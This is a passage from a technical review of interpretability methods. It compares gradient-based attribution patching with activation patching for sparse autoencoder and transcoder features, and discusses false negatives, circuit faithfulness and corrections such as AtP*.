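- The penalty makes the responses more linear than they are for ordinary SAEs.

The 97.7% is therefore good evidence that derivatives predict an edit's effect on a later feature that stays selected, but not that they find all the later features the edit affects.

### Better coefficients, worse outputs

Li found that recomputing the selection gave worse predictions of the model's output on the main Pythia-70M pair, even though it predicts the later coefficients much better.

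The test used 200 prompts such as "The teacher near the cabinets", which the model should continue with a verb that agrees with "teacher". Li edited each selected feature at layer 3 and measured the true change in the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. Li then predicted the layer 4 coefficients, wrote them into a clean run with the layer 4 error term held at its clean value, and measured the resulting change in the logit difference. The table covers the 4,893 edits with a true effect of at least 0.034.

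| What Li wrote into layer 4 | Mean error in the predicted effect, in logits |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate with the selection kept | 0.146 |
| The same, plus random entering features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True coefficients after the edit | 0.269 |
| Estimate with the selection recomputed | 0.285 |

The recomputed estimate has nearly twice the error of the usual one and does worse than predicting no effect. Errors in the predicted coefficients don't explain this, since the estimate does worse than predicting no change even with the true coefficients (fourth row).

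The problem is the error term, which also changes when features swap. Return to the TopK example, and suppose that the three features have perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and v₃, which also serve as the encoder's rows. The edit changes the activation like this:

- Before: 5.0v₁ + 3.0v₂ + 2.9v₃. The reconstruction is 5.0v₁ + 3.0v₂ and the error term is 2.9v₃.
- After: 5.0v₁ + 2.7v₂ + 2.9v₃. The reconstruction is 5.0v₁ + 2.9v₃ and the error term is 2.7v₂.

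The activation barely moved. The third feature's direction was first in the error term and then in the reconstruction. Combining the true new coefficients with the old error term gives 5.0v₁ + 5.8v₃, which counts the third feature twice and omits the second. The usual estimate gives 5.0v₁ + 2.7v₂ + 2.9v₃, which is exactly right, even though its relative error on the coefficients is 0.95.

Li found the same pattern with real features, which aren't perpendicular, and real edits, which are often larger. On the public TopK pairs, the combined change from entering and leaving features had a median length 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the activation's own change, and the change in the error term cancelled the excess. Patching in both the true coefficients and the new error term reproduced the edit's effect on the output almost perfectly.

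So far this result is based on one pair of SAEs and one task. Li had planned a second task, repeating a sequence of tokens, but dropped it because Pythia-70M got it wrong too often. The conflict should be much weaker for ReLU SAEs, where the entering and leaving features contribute only about 4.5% as much as the activation's own change, but Li didn't run the output test on them.

### What to predict instead of coefficients

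A TopK coefficient depends on the dictionary as well as the model. When two features swap places near the cutoff, their coefficients change by a large amount, even though the model's computation may barely change. A large coefficient error therefore matters for determining which features an edit turns on or off, but it may be harmless for measuring how one feature affects behavior through another.

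Li's comparison of SAEs trained from different random starting points also suggests that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because much of what one SAE pair selects lies just below the cutoff in another. Li rewrote one pair's feature-to-feature graph using combinations of another pair's features. This reproduced 85% of the squared size of the graph on the first pair's selected features, but only 47% when Li restricted the second pair to its own selected features. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

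Encoder scores are better for testing the gradient itself because they change smoothly and don't depend on which other features are selected. A study can report the error in these scores separately from the number of features that enter or leave the selected set, so that readers can distinguish a wrong derivative from a missed change in selection.

The error term matters even more for paths through several layers. Li predicted how removing or scaling a feature at layer 3 changes the feature coefficients at layer 5, going through the feature coefficients at layer 4. The median error was 0.884 with the usual estimate, 0.999 with the feature selection recomputed at each step, and 0.996 with the true layer 4 coefficients. Carrying the derivative through both blocks in the residual stream, and selecting features only at layer 5, reduced the error to 0.053. A graph that multiplies edges along a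 path therefore needs edges through the error terms as well as the features, or it can lose most of the effect.

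## What changes when the features come from a transcoder?

With transcoder features, a researcher can build a simplified copy of the model in which the gradient predicts exactly how one feature affects another. The prediction can still be wrong for the original model, and published tests measure only part of this error. Using transcoders makes much less difference when estimating a feature's effect on the model's output. A transcoder feature adds a fixed direction to an MLP's output, so its slope is the same kind of dot product as for an SAE feature, and curvature causes the same errors.

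### How a transcoder replaces an MLP

An SAE on an MLP's output shows which features are present there, but not how earlier features produced them. The path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the slope from one feature to another differs from input to input. A transcoder bypasses the neurons. It reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y:

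f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared difference between y and ŷ, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients f. Each feature i has an encoder row w_i, which computes its score from x, and a decoder direction d_i, which it adds to the output in proportion to its coefficient. The error term is y − ŷ.

Two groups published a linear way of tracing circuits through transcoders in 2024. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, showed that an earlier feature i contributes this much to the score of a later feature j at the same token:

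contribution = f_i × (d_i · w_j)

Only f_i depends on the prompt. The derivation assumes that feature j is active, and its extension to attention heads holds the attention weights fixed. Without looking at the text, Dunefsky and colleagues used these contributions to work out what features in GPT-2 Small respond to. They correctly identified a feature that fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Their evidence is a few case studies, and they acknowledge that a more systematic analysis would strengthen it.

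In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built whole graphs for GPT-2 Small from transcoders and SAEs. They proved that the value of the final node equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting nodes, which lets them score a pruned circuit without running the model again. They see it as an advantage that this score ignores backup behavior, in which other parts of the model compensate for an ablated one. But the effect measured by activation patching includes that compensation, so their score can't show whether attribution patching agrees with activation patching.

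### Writing to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output at that layer and at every later layer. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec(k→ℓ) f_k

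A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives shorter circuits than separate transcoders for each layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders give a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them with features in layer 1.

The true effect of a feature is also harder to define when the feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 0.5 at layer 3, and in the original model the layer 3 MLP produces that 0.5 in response to the 1.0. Subtracting the 1.0 at layer 2 already removes the 0.5 at layer 3, so a researcher who also subtracts the feature's layer 3 contribution removes the 0.5 twice.

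Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They compute the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold the MLPs in that range at those values, and let later MLPs respond. The measured effect depends on the chosen range, so a CLT feature has no single true effect, unlike a per-layer transcoder feature, which writes to only one layer's MLP output.

### The frozen replacement model

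For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a local replacement model by making three changes to the original:

- Replace each MLP with the transcoder's prediction plus the error term from the clean run.
- Hold all attention weights at their clean values.
- Hold the number that each normalization step divides by at its clean value.

On the clean prompt, this model gives exactly the same outputs as the original by construction, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026).

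The only operations left between one feature and the next are addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. The score of feature j is therefore

score_j = constant + Σ f_i W_ij

The weight W_ij sums every path from feature i's decoder to feature j's encoder through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The constant covers everything else, including token embeddings, biases and error terms. Setting f_i to zero changes the score by exactly −f_i W_ij, and a gradient that stops at the other MLP outputs gives the same number. These contributions are the edges between features in an attribution graph.

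Effects that pass through other features need one more condition, which is that the set of active features stays the same. An active ReLU or JumpReLU feature has a coefficient equal to its score, so the whole chain is then linear. For example, suppose feature S has a coefficient of 4 and affects feature T both directly and through feature M:

- The weights are 0.5 from S to T, 0.25 from S to M, and 1 from M to T.
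- The score of M is 0.25 × 4 − 0.4 = 0.6, where the −0.4 comes from other inputs.
- The slope of T's score with respect to S is 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so the gradient estimate for removing S is 0.75 × (−4) = −3.0.

If M responded linearly, removing S would lower M from 0.6 to −0.4 and change T's score by −2.0 − 1.0 = −3.0, as predicted. But the ReLU prevents M from going below zero, so the change is −2.0 − 0.6 = −2.6.

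Attribution for TopK transcoders depends on a similar condition. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that attribution is linear only if the target feature stays among those selected. Li's results for SAEs show that single edits often change which features TopK selects.

The frozen gradient also differs from the one in ordinary attribution patching, which includes the first-order response of attention and normalization. Recall the earlier normalization example, where a feature contributes a length of 4 to the residual stream and everything else contributes a length of 3 at right angles to it. Removing the feature has these effects after normalization:

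| Component | True change | Ordinary gradient estimate | Frozen gradient estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The feature's own | −0.80 | −0.29 | −0.80 |
| Everything else | +0.40 | +0.38 | 0 |

Freezing is correct for the feature's own component but leaves out the change in everything else. Evidence that one of these gradients is accurate therefore doesn't show that the other is.

### Why the original model can respond differently

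**Reconstruction error.** The error term makes the replacement model match the original on the clean prompt, but it stays fixed when an edit changes the original MLP's output. The resulting mismatch depends on how much the error would have changed, which can be a lot even if it starts at zero. Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of a number x, and a transcoder feature computes 2x − 2. At x = 2, both give 2, so the error is zero. If an edit lowers x to 1.5, the MLP's output falls by 0.5 and the transcoder's by 1.0.

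An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread also uses the absolute value function to show that a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism. CLTs may be especially prone to this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a CLT can rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. Editing a middle step would then change the original model's output in a way the CLT can't predict.

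Large errors on the clean prompt are a problem too, because they leave parts of the graph unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLTs had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal.

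**Attention and normalization.** An edit can change how much weight an attention head gives each position as well as what it copies from there. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on one position, and the content there would add 5 to a later feature's score at full weight. The feature we remove supplies 2 of the 5, and other positions contribute nothing. With attention frozen, the score falls by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If removing the feature also lowers the weight to 0.3, the score falls from 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. This drop of 3.1 is almost twice the frozen-attention estimate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the same warning about its own graphs, in which direct effects are exact but exclude any effect on attention patterns.

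**Features that switch on or off.** Feature M in the earlier example made the estimate too large by switching off, but a feature that switches on can make it too small. If S was holding a feature's score down at −3, and removing S raises that score to 1, the feature becomes active and can affect everything after it. The estimate leaves out these effects because the gradient through the feature was zero.

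A researcher can separate these causes by making the same edit in a series of models, each with one more part free to respond:

| Model | What the change from the previous row measures |
| --- | --- |
| Frozen replacement model with the set of active features fixed | – (this is the frozen gradient estimate) |
| The same, with features free to switch on and off | Switching |
| Original MLPs, with attention and normalization frozen | Change in reconstruction error |
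| The same, with normalization free to respond | Normalization |
| The same, with attention free to respond | Attention |

The last row is ordinary activation patching. If every row uses the same measurement, either the output metric or the score that a later encoder computes from the residual stream, the differences between rows add up exactly to the gap between the frozen estimate and the true effect. In the example with S, M and T, the first two rows give −3.0 and −2.6, so switching accounts for 0.4. The split depends somewhat on the order in which the researcher frees the parts, because their effects can interact.

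### How Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs

Ameisen and colleagues compared their graphs with interventions in the original model, but they mostly tested a measure called influence instead of the gradient estimate. To compute it, they take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each feature by their sum, so that they add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path and add up the paths. With A as the matrix of shares, the total is

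B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Influence has no sign, so the effects of opposing paths can't cancel. If one feature raises another by 2 through one path and lowers it by 2 through a second path, the gradient estimate of the total effect is zero, but the influence is large.

One test on 20 prompts measured how ablating each feature changed the model's output, using the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. A feature's influence on the output predicted the logarithm of this divergence better than its direct edge to the output did, and both did better than the feature's coefficient. This supports using influence to prune a graph, but the test didn't cover signed effects such as a change in logit difference.

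A second test measured effects between features by ablating each feature in the graph, using constrained patching from the feature's own layer to two layers later, and recording the change in later features relative to their original coefficients. The average Spearman correlation between influence and the magnitude of this change was 0.72 over 20 prompts. In the scatter plots for three examples, relatively few pairs had the combination of low influence and large effect that a false negative would produce.

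There are two reasons to be cautious about the 0.72. First, Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, interventions are almost guaranteed to agree with direct edges, because both depend on the same fixed weights. Agreement is fully guaranteed when the target feature reads from the last layer of the patched range. The informative cases are indirect effects, where one feature changes a third by changing a second. Second, a feature that was inactive on the clean prompt has no original coefficient to divide by, so this measure can't score features that switch on.

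They also compared the whole replacement model with the original. They made the same change to both models at a single token position and compared how the activations moved in later layers. The change was adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder direction, or altering an earlier feature.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two responses of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have this error, because their squared difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either one. The replacement model therefore gets the size of the response about right, but the error is still √0.4, or about 63%, of the length of the true response.

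Agreement gets much worse over more layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size. This is plausible because normalization in the original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which limits how much a change can grow. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower than the CLT's after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster after several layers.

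This comparison let features in the replacement model switch on and off, and it froze attention in both models. The gap therefore reflects both changes in reconstruction error and the effect of normalization, but not attention. Unfreezing normalization separately, as in the table above, would show whether the suspicion about it is right.

### Inactive features and missing attention circuits

By default, the graphs include only features that are active on the prompt, which can omit features needed to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include these features even though the suppression makes them inactive.

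The linear formula can handle inactive features. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT* that a feature's score still splits exactly into contributions when the feature is inactive. If an inactive feature is at the start of an edge, its contribution is a patch value from a contrasting prompt multiplied by W_ij. The practical difficulty is choosing which of millions of inactive features to include. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known person and an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They also suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on.

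A more serious omission is why the model attends to particular tokens. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model should continue with "Sally". An attention head produces the answer by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" features to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". On a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but omits how the model determined that B was correct.

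If the gradient is computed with attention weights frozen, a feature that acts only by changing those weights gets an estimated effect of zero, however large its true effect. Ordinary attribution patching could still detect the feature because it includes the gradient through the attention weights, although saturation may make the estimate too small. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues used to check their graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can't reveal this kind of false negative.

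### Tests on open models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, open software for building these graphs and editing features, with transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one case study, Gemma-2-2B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the coefficients of the Texas features by −4 and set California features to 10 times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303.

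This shows that the chosen features can control the answer. It provides little evidence about the accuracy of the edges, because the edits were much larger than an ablation and changed several features at once. The case studies do not report how well predicted effects correlate with measured ones.

Mazur and colleagues tested their graphs for FLUX.1[schnell], an open model that generates images from text. They scaled transcoder features up or down, and annotators who didn't know the experimental condition compared the images with and without the edit. At a matched budget, editing features chosen from the graph overcame the model's default color for an object more often than editing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than editing features chosen because they were active at the same time. These results are evidence that the graphs help researchers choose features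 to edit, but because the outcome is the final image, they don't show whether the sizes of individual edges are right.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports how well predicted effects match measured ones, but for SAE features rather than transcoder features. Some of these SAE features summarize a whole turn of a conversation. The predictions are signed edge weights, and the measurements are changes in the target feature's score. The signs agreed in nearly 100% of cases, and the correlations indicated substantial agreement.

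The SAE study comes closest to testing the gradient directly, because it compares a signed prediction with the observed change. But its 36,000 interventions cover only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph. The near-perfect sign agreement is good evidence that strong edges are real, but the test can't show whether any weak edges have strong effects.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares attribution patching with activation patching for single transcoder features on an output metric such as a logit difference. It is therefore unknown how well the ordinary gradient estimate ranks these features in a language model, how often it gets the sign of an effect wrong, or how many important features it misses. It is also unknown how much of the frozen estimate's error comes from attention, because the tests on language models with transcoders either hold attention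 fixed or don't measure its contribution separately.

Hanna and colleagues' software already makes this comparison possible, because it works with public per-layer transcoders and can edit individual features. A researcher could use it to patch features in Gemma-2-2B with values from a contrasting prompt, including features that are inactive on the clean prompt, and record both gradient estimates alongside the true effect. Until someone does this, the nearest evidence for the ordinary gradient estimate is Marks and colleagues' scatter plots for SAEs on the MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. Those plots are relevant because patching a transcoder feature would make the same kind of edit to an MLP output.

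## What do false negatives do to a discovered circuit?

A false negative removes a feature and all its edges from the circuit, and the usual checks often miss the omission. Running activation patching on only the top-ranked features doesn't test the ones that were left out. Measuring the finished circuit's performance can also miss the omission, because a circuit can reproduce the model's behavior without containing everything the model uses.

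### From a small estimate to a missing step

Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of every feature and error term and keep those whose estimated effect is above a threshold. They then estimate the edges and apply a second threshold. Finally, people label the remaining features. A feature that falls below the first threshold can't appear in any later step.

One false negative can cause others upstream. Suppose a noun feature affects the output only by activating a number feature, and each has a true effect of 0.4. If saturated attention after the number feature makes that feature's slope five times too small, its estimated effect is 0.08. By the chain rule, the noun feature's slope is the number feature's slope times a constant, so its estimate is also 0.08. A cutoff of 0.1 then removes both features from the circuit. A verb feature after the saturated attention keeps its correct estimate,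 so the circuit appears to start at the verb feature.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) investigates a real SAE circuit with a gap of this kind. The circuit explains how Pythia-70M predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. It includes a layer 3 attention feature that promotes the next item in a sequence but has no incoming edges. Mueller reran the same method with the feature's own activation as the metric. The new circuit has layer 0 features for specific numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features for increasing sequences. It also changed the interpretation of the layer 3 feature, which turned out to respond mainly to numbers and not to ordered lists in general.

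Mueller attributes the missing features to the original circuit keeping only features with a sizeable effect on the output. Feature A can change feature B, and B can change the output, while A has no net effect on the output because it also acts through another path that offsets the first. Activation patching would then drop A too. Mueller didn't compare the estimates with true effects, so some of the missing features may have been ordinary false negatives.

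A missing feature matters most when someone edits a model based on its circuit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those related to gender. If a gender feature's estimated effect had been too small to include it in the circuit, the person would not have seen it and the classifier would have kept using it. The circuit seems to have missed little in this case, since the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender on balanced data fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where chance is 50%. Marks and colleagues found the circuit with integrated gradients, so the result is only indirect evidence about plain attribution patching.

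### Checking the top of the list

One forward pass is enough to detect a false positive, so Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives and didn't measure how common false positives are.

Zhang and Wang found that the gradient estimate ranked attention head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small 27th, while its true effect ranked 7th. Over 50 indirect-object prompts, its true effect was 0.765 and its gradient estimate was 0.174. Someone who ran activation patching on the top 20 heads by estimate would get exact effects for all 20, including 19 of the true top 20. That list could look complete, because nothing in the results would point to L4H11.

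A longer list helps less than the overlap scores suggest. The estimated list overlaps with the true one by 93% for the top 15 heads, 95% for the top 20 and 96% for the top 26, but it misses exactly one head each time, L4H11.

Zhang and Wang could identify this error only because they had patched all 144 heads. They published no ranks for SAE features, but their average errors imply that, among the features they tested, none at layer 5 and at most two at layer 9 had an error as large as L4H11's (0.765 − 0.174 = 0.59).

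### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues developed fixes for the two causes of false negatives described earlier, saturated attention and effects that cancel each other out. Attribution patching with both fixes is called AtP\*.

**The QK fix** deals with saturated attention. It applies to patches on queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes its scores. Instead of trusting the gradient through the softmax, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

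estimate = Σ_k (patched weight_k − clean weight_k) × dm/d(weight_k)

In the earlier example of saturated attention, the QK fix uses the attention weight's full drop of 0.96 instead of the gradient's estimate of 0.14. Applying the fix to all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

GradDrop deals with cancellation. For each layer in turn, it zeroes the gradient through that layer's output and computes a new estimate for every component. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because zeroing a component's own layer removes its whole estimate. This takes one backward pass per layer.

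Take the earlier feature with a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, whose estimate was 0.01 instead of 0.10. Suppose the feature is in an MLP's output, the model has 12 layers, and the indirect part runs through just one of them:

- Zeroing the feature's own layer gives an estimate of 0.
- Zeroing the layer that carries the indirect part gives 1.00.
- Zeroing any of the other ten layers gives 0.01.

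The GradDrop score is (0 + 1.00 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. It matches the true effect only by coincidence. If the true effect had been 0.01, GradDrop would still have given 0.10, a false positive that a single forward pass can detect.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt pair about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, the QK fix accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Among neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst false negatives. Two of these had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct connection to the output. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

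GradDrop helped less in averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The AtP\* paper recommends AtP\* for single prompt pairs, but plain attribution patching for neurons averaged over many prompts and for other components that don't feed straight into a nonlinearity.

None of these tests covered dictionary features. GradDrop should transfer easily, since it changes only the backward pass. The QK fix is harder to transfer, because a residual-stream feature feeds into the queries and keys of every later head, and each feature would need its own set of new attention weights. Li tried the closest equivalent, recomputing one block's attention weights exactly for feature-to-feature effects, but this helped little unless Li also recomputed the TopK selection.

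Zhang and Wang implemented AtP\* themselves, and it reduced the error modestly in Pythia-410M, from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for the inputs of MLP neurons. These figures may not apply to the original method. Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, which the original GradDrop does not do. They also list AtP\* as using the same compute as plain attribution patching, although the original GradDrop adds compute.

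### Searching the dropped features

Suppose 20,000 features could have an effect and 100 of them matter. A researcher keeps the 100 features with the largest attribution patching estimates, and 90 of these matter. Running activation patching on the kept features reveals the 10 false positives, but it doesn't find the 10 missed features, which are among the 19,900 that the researcher dropped.

If the researcher checks 300 dropped features at random, the sample will contain an average of 300 × 10 / 19,900, or about 0.15, missed features. The chance of finding none is 86%. As calculated earlier, finding none in a sample of 300 only limits the share of dropped features that matter to about 1%, which here is up to 199 features. Recall could then be as low as 90 / (90 + 199), or 31%, so the researcher learns very little from the most likely outcome of this audit. To have a 95% chance of finding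 at least one of the 10, the researcher would need to check about 5,150 features.

Sampling just below the cutoff is more efficient if many of the misses are near it. If five of the 10 misses were among the next 500 features ranked by estimate, checking 300 of those 500 at random would find three on average. But saturation and cancellation can push a feature's estimate close to zero, and this sample wouldn't include those features.

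Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic that tests many dropped components in each forward pass:

1. Set aside the top components by estimate.
2. Patch a random subset of the rest together, including each with a small probability p, and record the change in the metric. Repeat this many times.
3. For each component, subtract the average result of the subsets without it from the average result of the subsets with it. If effects simply add up, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's true effect.
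4. Use a t-test for each component to find the smallest effect size that the data rule out. The largest of these values is an upper bound on any single missed effect.

With p = 0.01, each run patches about 199 of the 19,900 dropped features. After 10,000 runs, each feature has been patched about 100 times. If the runs' results have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for each feature is about 0.1 / √100 = 0.01. Even if no dropped feature has any effect, the largest of the 19,900 differences will be around 0.04 by chance. A 99% bound lies another 2.3 standard errors higher, at about 0.06. The researcher could then be fairly confident that no single dropped feature has an effect above 0.06.

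For one prompt pair, the diagnostic saves only about half the compute, since patching all 19,900 features takes 19,900 runs. It saves much more when averaging over 100 prompt pairs, because patching every feature would take almost two million runs, while the diagnostic can spread its 10,000 runs across the pairs. It may need more runs if effects vary a lot between prompts. Because the bound applies to average effects in this case, the diagnostic can still miss a feature that matters on only one prompt.

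Sparsity makes it easier to patch every component. Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with 10 to 20 active features per token in place of 500 neurons, which reduces the number of components by a factor of 20 to 50. For a small model and a few short prompts, it is feasible to patch them all and measure recall exactly.

### What faithfulness and completeness detect

Researchers also test the circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces by itself. Marks and colleagues define it as

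faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the metric when every feature outside the circuit C takes its average value, m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric when every feature takes its average value. A circuit is complete if it contains everything relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues measure completeness by ablating the circuit and applying the same formula to the rest of the model. A score near zero means that the rest can't perform the task.

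The two scores detect different misses. Suppose the metric has three parts, each worth 1:

- Feature S contributes its part alone.
- Features A₁ and A₂ contribute the second part only if both are present.
- Features O₁ and O₂ contribute the third part if either is present.

The full model scores 3, and ablating everything gives 0.

| Missing from the circuit | Faithfulness of the circuit (ideal: 1) | Faithfulness of the rest (ideal: 0) |
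| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| S | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A₁ | 0.67 | 0 |
| O₁ | 1 | 0.33 |
| O₁ and O₂ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A circuit without A₁ passes the completeness test, and a circuit without O₁ passes the faithfulness test, so both scores are needed. Neither score shows which feature is missing.

Missing a feature that lowers the metric can hide other misses. Suppose a model scores 3 because some features add 4 and another subtracts 1. A circuit that omits only the negative feature has a faithfulness of 4/3. If the circuit also omits a feature that adds 1, its faithfulness returns to 1.

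A low faithfulness score is also hard to interpret. For verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1 to get a readable circuit of 86 features and error terms, but its faithfulness is only 0.21. The rest of the performance could depend on many features with true effects just below 0.1, or on a few important features whose estimated effects were small.

Their faithfulness test also couldn't detect features missing from the first layers, because they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onward. They started there because early features tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test data. But the estimates that attribution patching made too small were in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream.

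Their circuits did well on completeness. Ablating only a few of a circuit's features eliminated the model's performance, even with all error terms left in place. The features outside the circuit therefore can't perform the task alone, but some of them may still be necessary, as with A₁.

### Redundant features

Activation patching has false negatives of its own. In the example above, setting O₁ to zero changes nothing while O₂ is present, and vice versa, so each feature has a true effect of zero. If the response is flat around the clean values, each feature's gradient estimate is also zero. The two methods then agree, and the circuit contains neither feature. Better estimates can't solve this problem, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their correction doesn't establish completeness.

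Patching in the opposite direction finds both O₁ and O₂. The researcher starts from the contrasting run, in which both features are absent, and restores one at a time, and either one brings back the third part of the metric. But this direction misses A₁ and A₂, since restoring one without the other has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the same trade-off with a three-component circuit.

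*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how this affects automated circuit discovery. A search that removes edges one by one, such as ACDC, keeps one of two redundant edges, because the second becomes essential once the first is gone. Which one it keeps depends on the search order. Attribution patching calculates every estimate with both edges present, so it misses both.

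They tested this on edges between attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small, using three tasks and three discovery methods. For each method, they compared ordinary circuits with circuits that combined both directions of patching. With equal numbers of edges, the two kinds were about equally faithful, but removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage, which means they were more complete. The difference was largest for attribution patching.

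Chen and colleagues classified an edge as redundant if only the second direction of patching found it, so the classification depends on the method. In the indirect-object circuit, the redundant edges almost always came from components with the same function, which suggests they were backups for each other. In a separate check, removing one such edge had little effect on the output, as expected.

Kramár and colleagues point out that later components may also change their behavior to compensate for a patch, which reduces the patched component's measured effect even when the model has no duplicate of it. Measuring only the direct effect on the output avoids this, but that effect is zero at every position before the last token, so a circuit based on it would omit all processing at those positions.

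Searching for redundancy by testing pairs is also impractical, since 20,000 features form about 200 million pairs. The random-subset diagnostic doesn't solve the problem either. If ablating O₁ and O₂ together changes the metric by 1 but ablating either alone changes nothing, the diagnostic's expected estimate for each is p × 1, or 0.01 with p = 0.01, well below the bound of 0.06 in the earlier example.

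### Learned masks

Another approach is to choose all the features jointly. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, describes training a mask, which keeps or ablates each SAE feature, to match the full model's logit difference using few features. The experiments used four residual-stream SAEs and no error terms, and compared the masks with circuits chosen by thresholding integrated gradients.

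The masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients, with fewer features, on every task. The gap was largest for predicting what Python prints when a program looks up a dictionary key, where integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance. The two methods were closer on verb agreement.

In the completeness test, however, ablating the whole circuit brought performance close to zero with both methods, and integrated gradients sometimes came slightly closer. Redundant features could explain this. Training a mask to match the model with few features does not reward keeping a second feature that does the same job, while a threshold keeps both if each has a large enough estimate.

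The report also runs a stricter completeness test on a mask circuit of 55 features for verb agreement, ablating random sets of 14 features from both the circuit and the full model. If the model had backups outside the circuit, it should have lost less performance than the circuit did. The losses were similar for many of the sets, which is encouraging, but the test used only five sets.

These results show that thresholding estimates can produce a much worse circuit than the SAEs allow, but not how much of the difference comes from false negatives. Integrated gradients might have given important features small estimates, or the estimates might have been accurate and the circuit worse because each feature was scored separately. A third circuit, chosen by thresholding the true effects from activation patching, would distinguish these explanations. If it performed as well as the masks, errors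 in the estimates would explain the difference. If it performed no better than the integrated gradients circuit, more accurate estimates wouldn't help.

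## Which corrections restore agreement, and what do they cost?

For a single feature, the most accurate corrections to the gradient estimate take more compute than activation patching, which gives the exact effect. A correction saves compute only if many features share its extra passes. Most methods share passes by changing all those features at once, which can give the wrong effect for each one.

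For comparison, one exact patch takes one forward pass, and one gradient takes about as much compute as three.

### Integrated gradients

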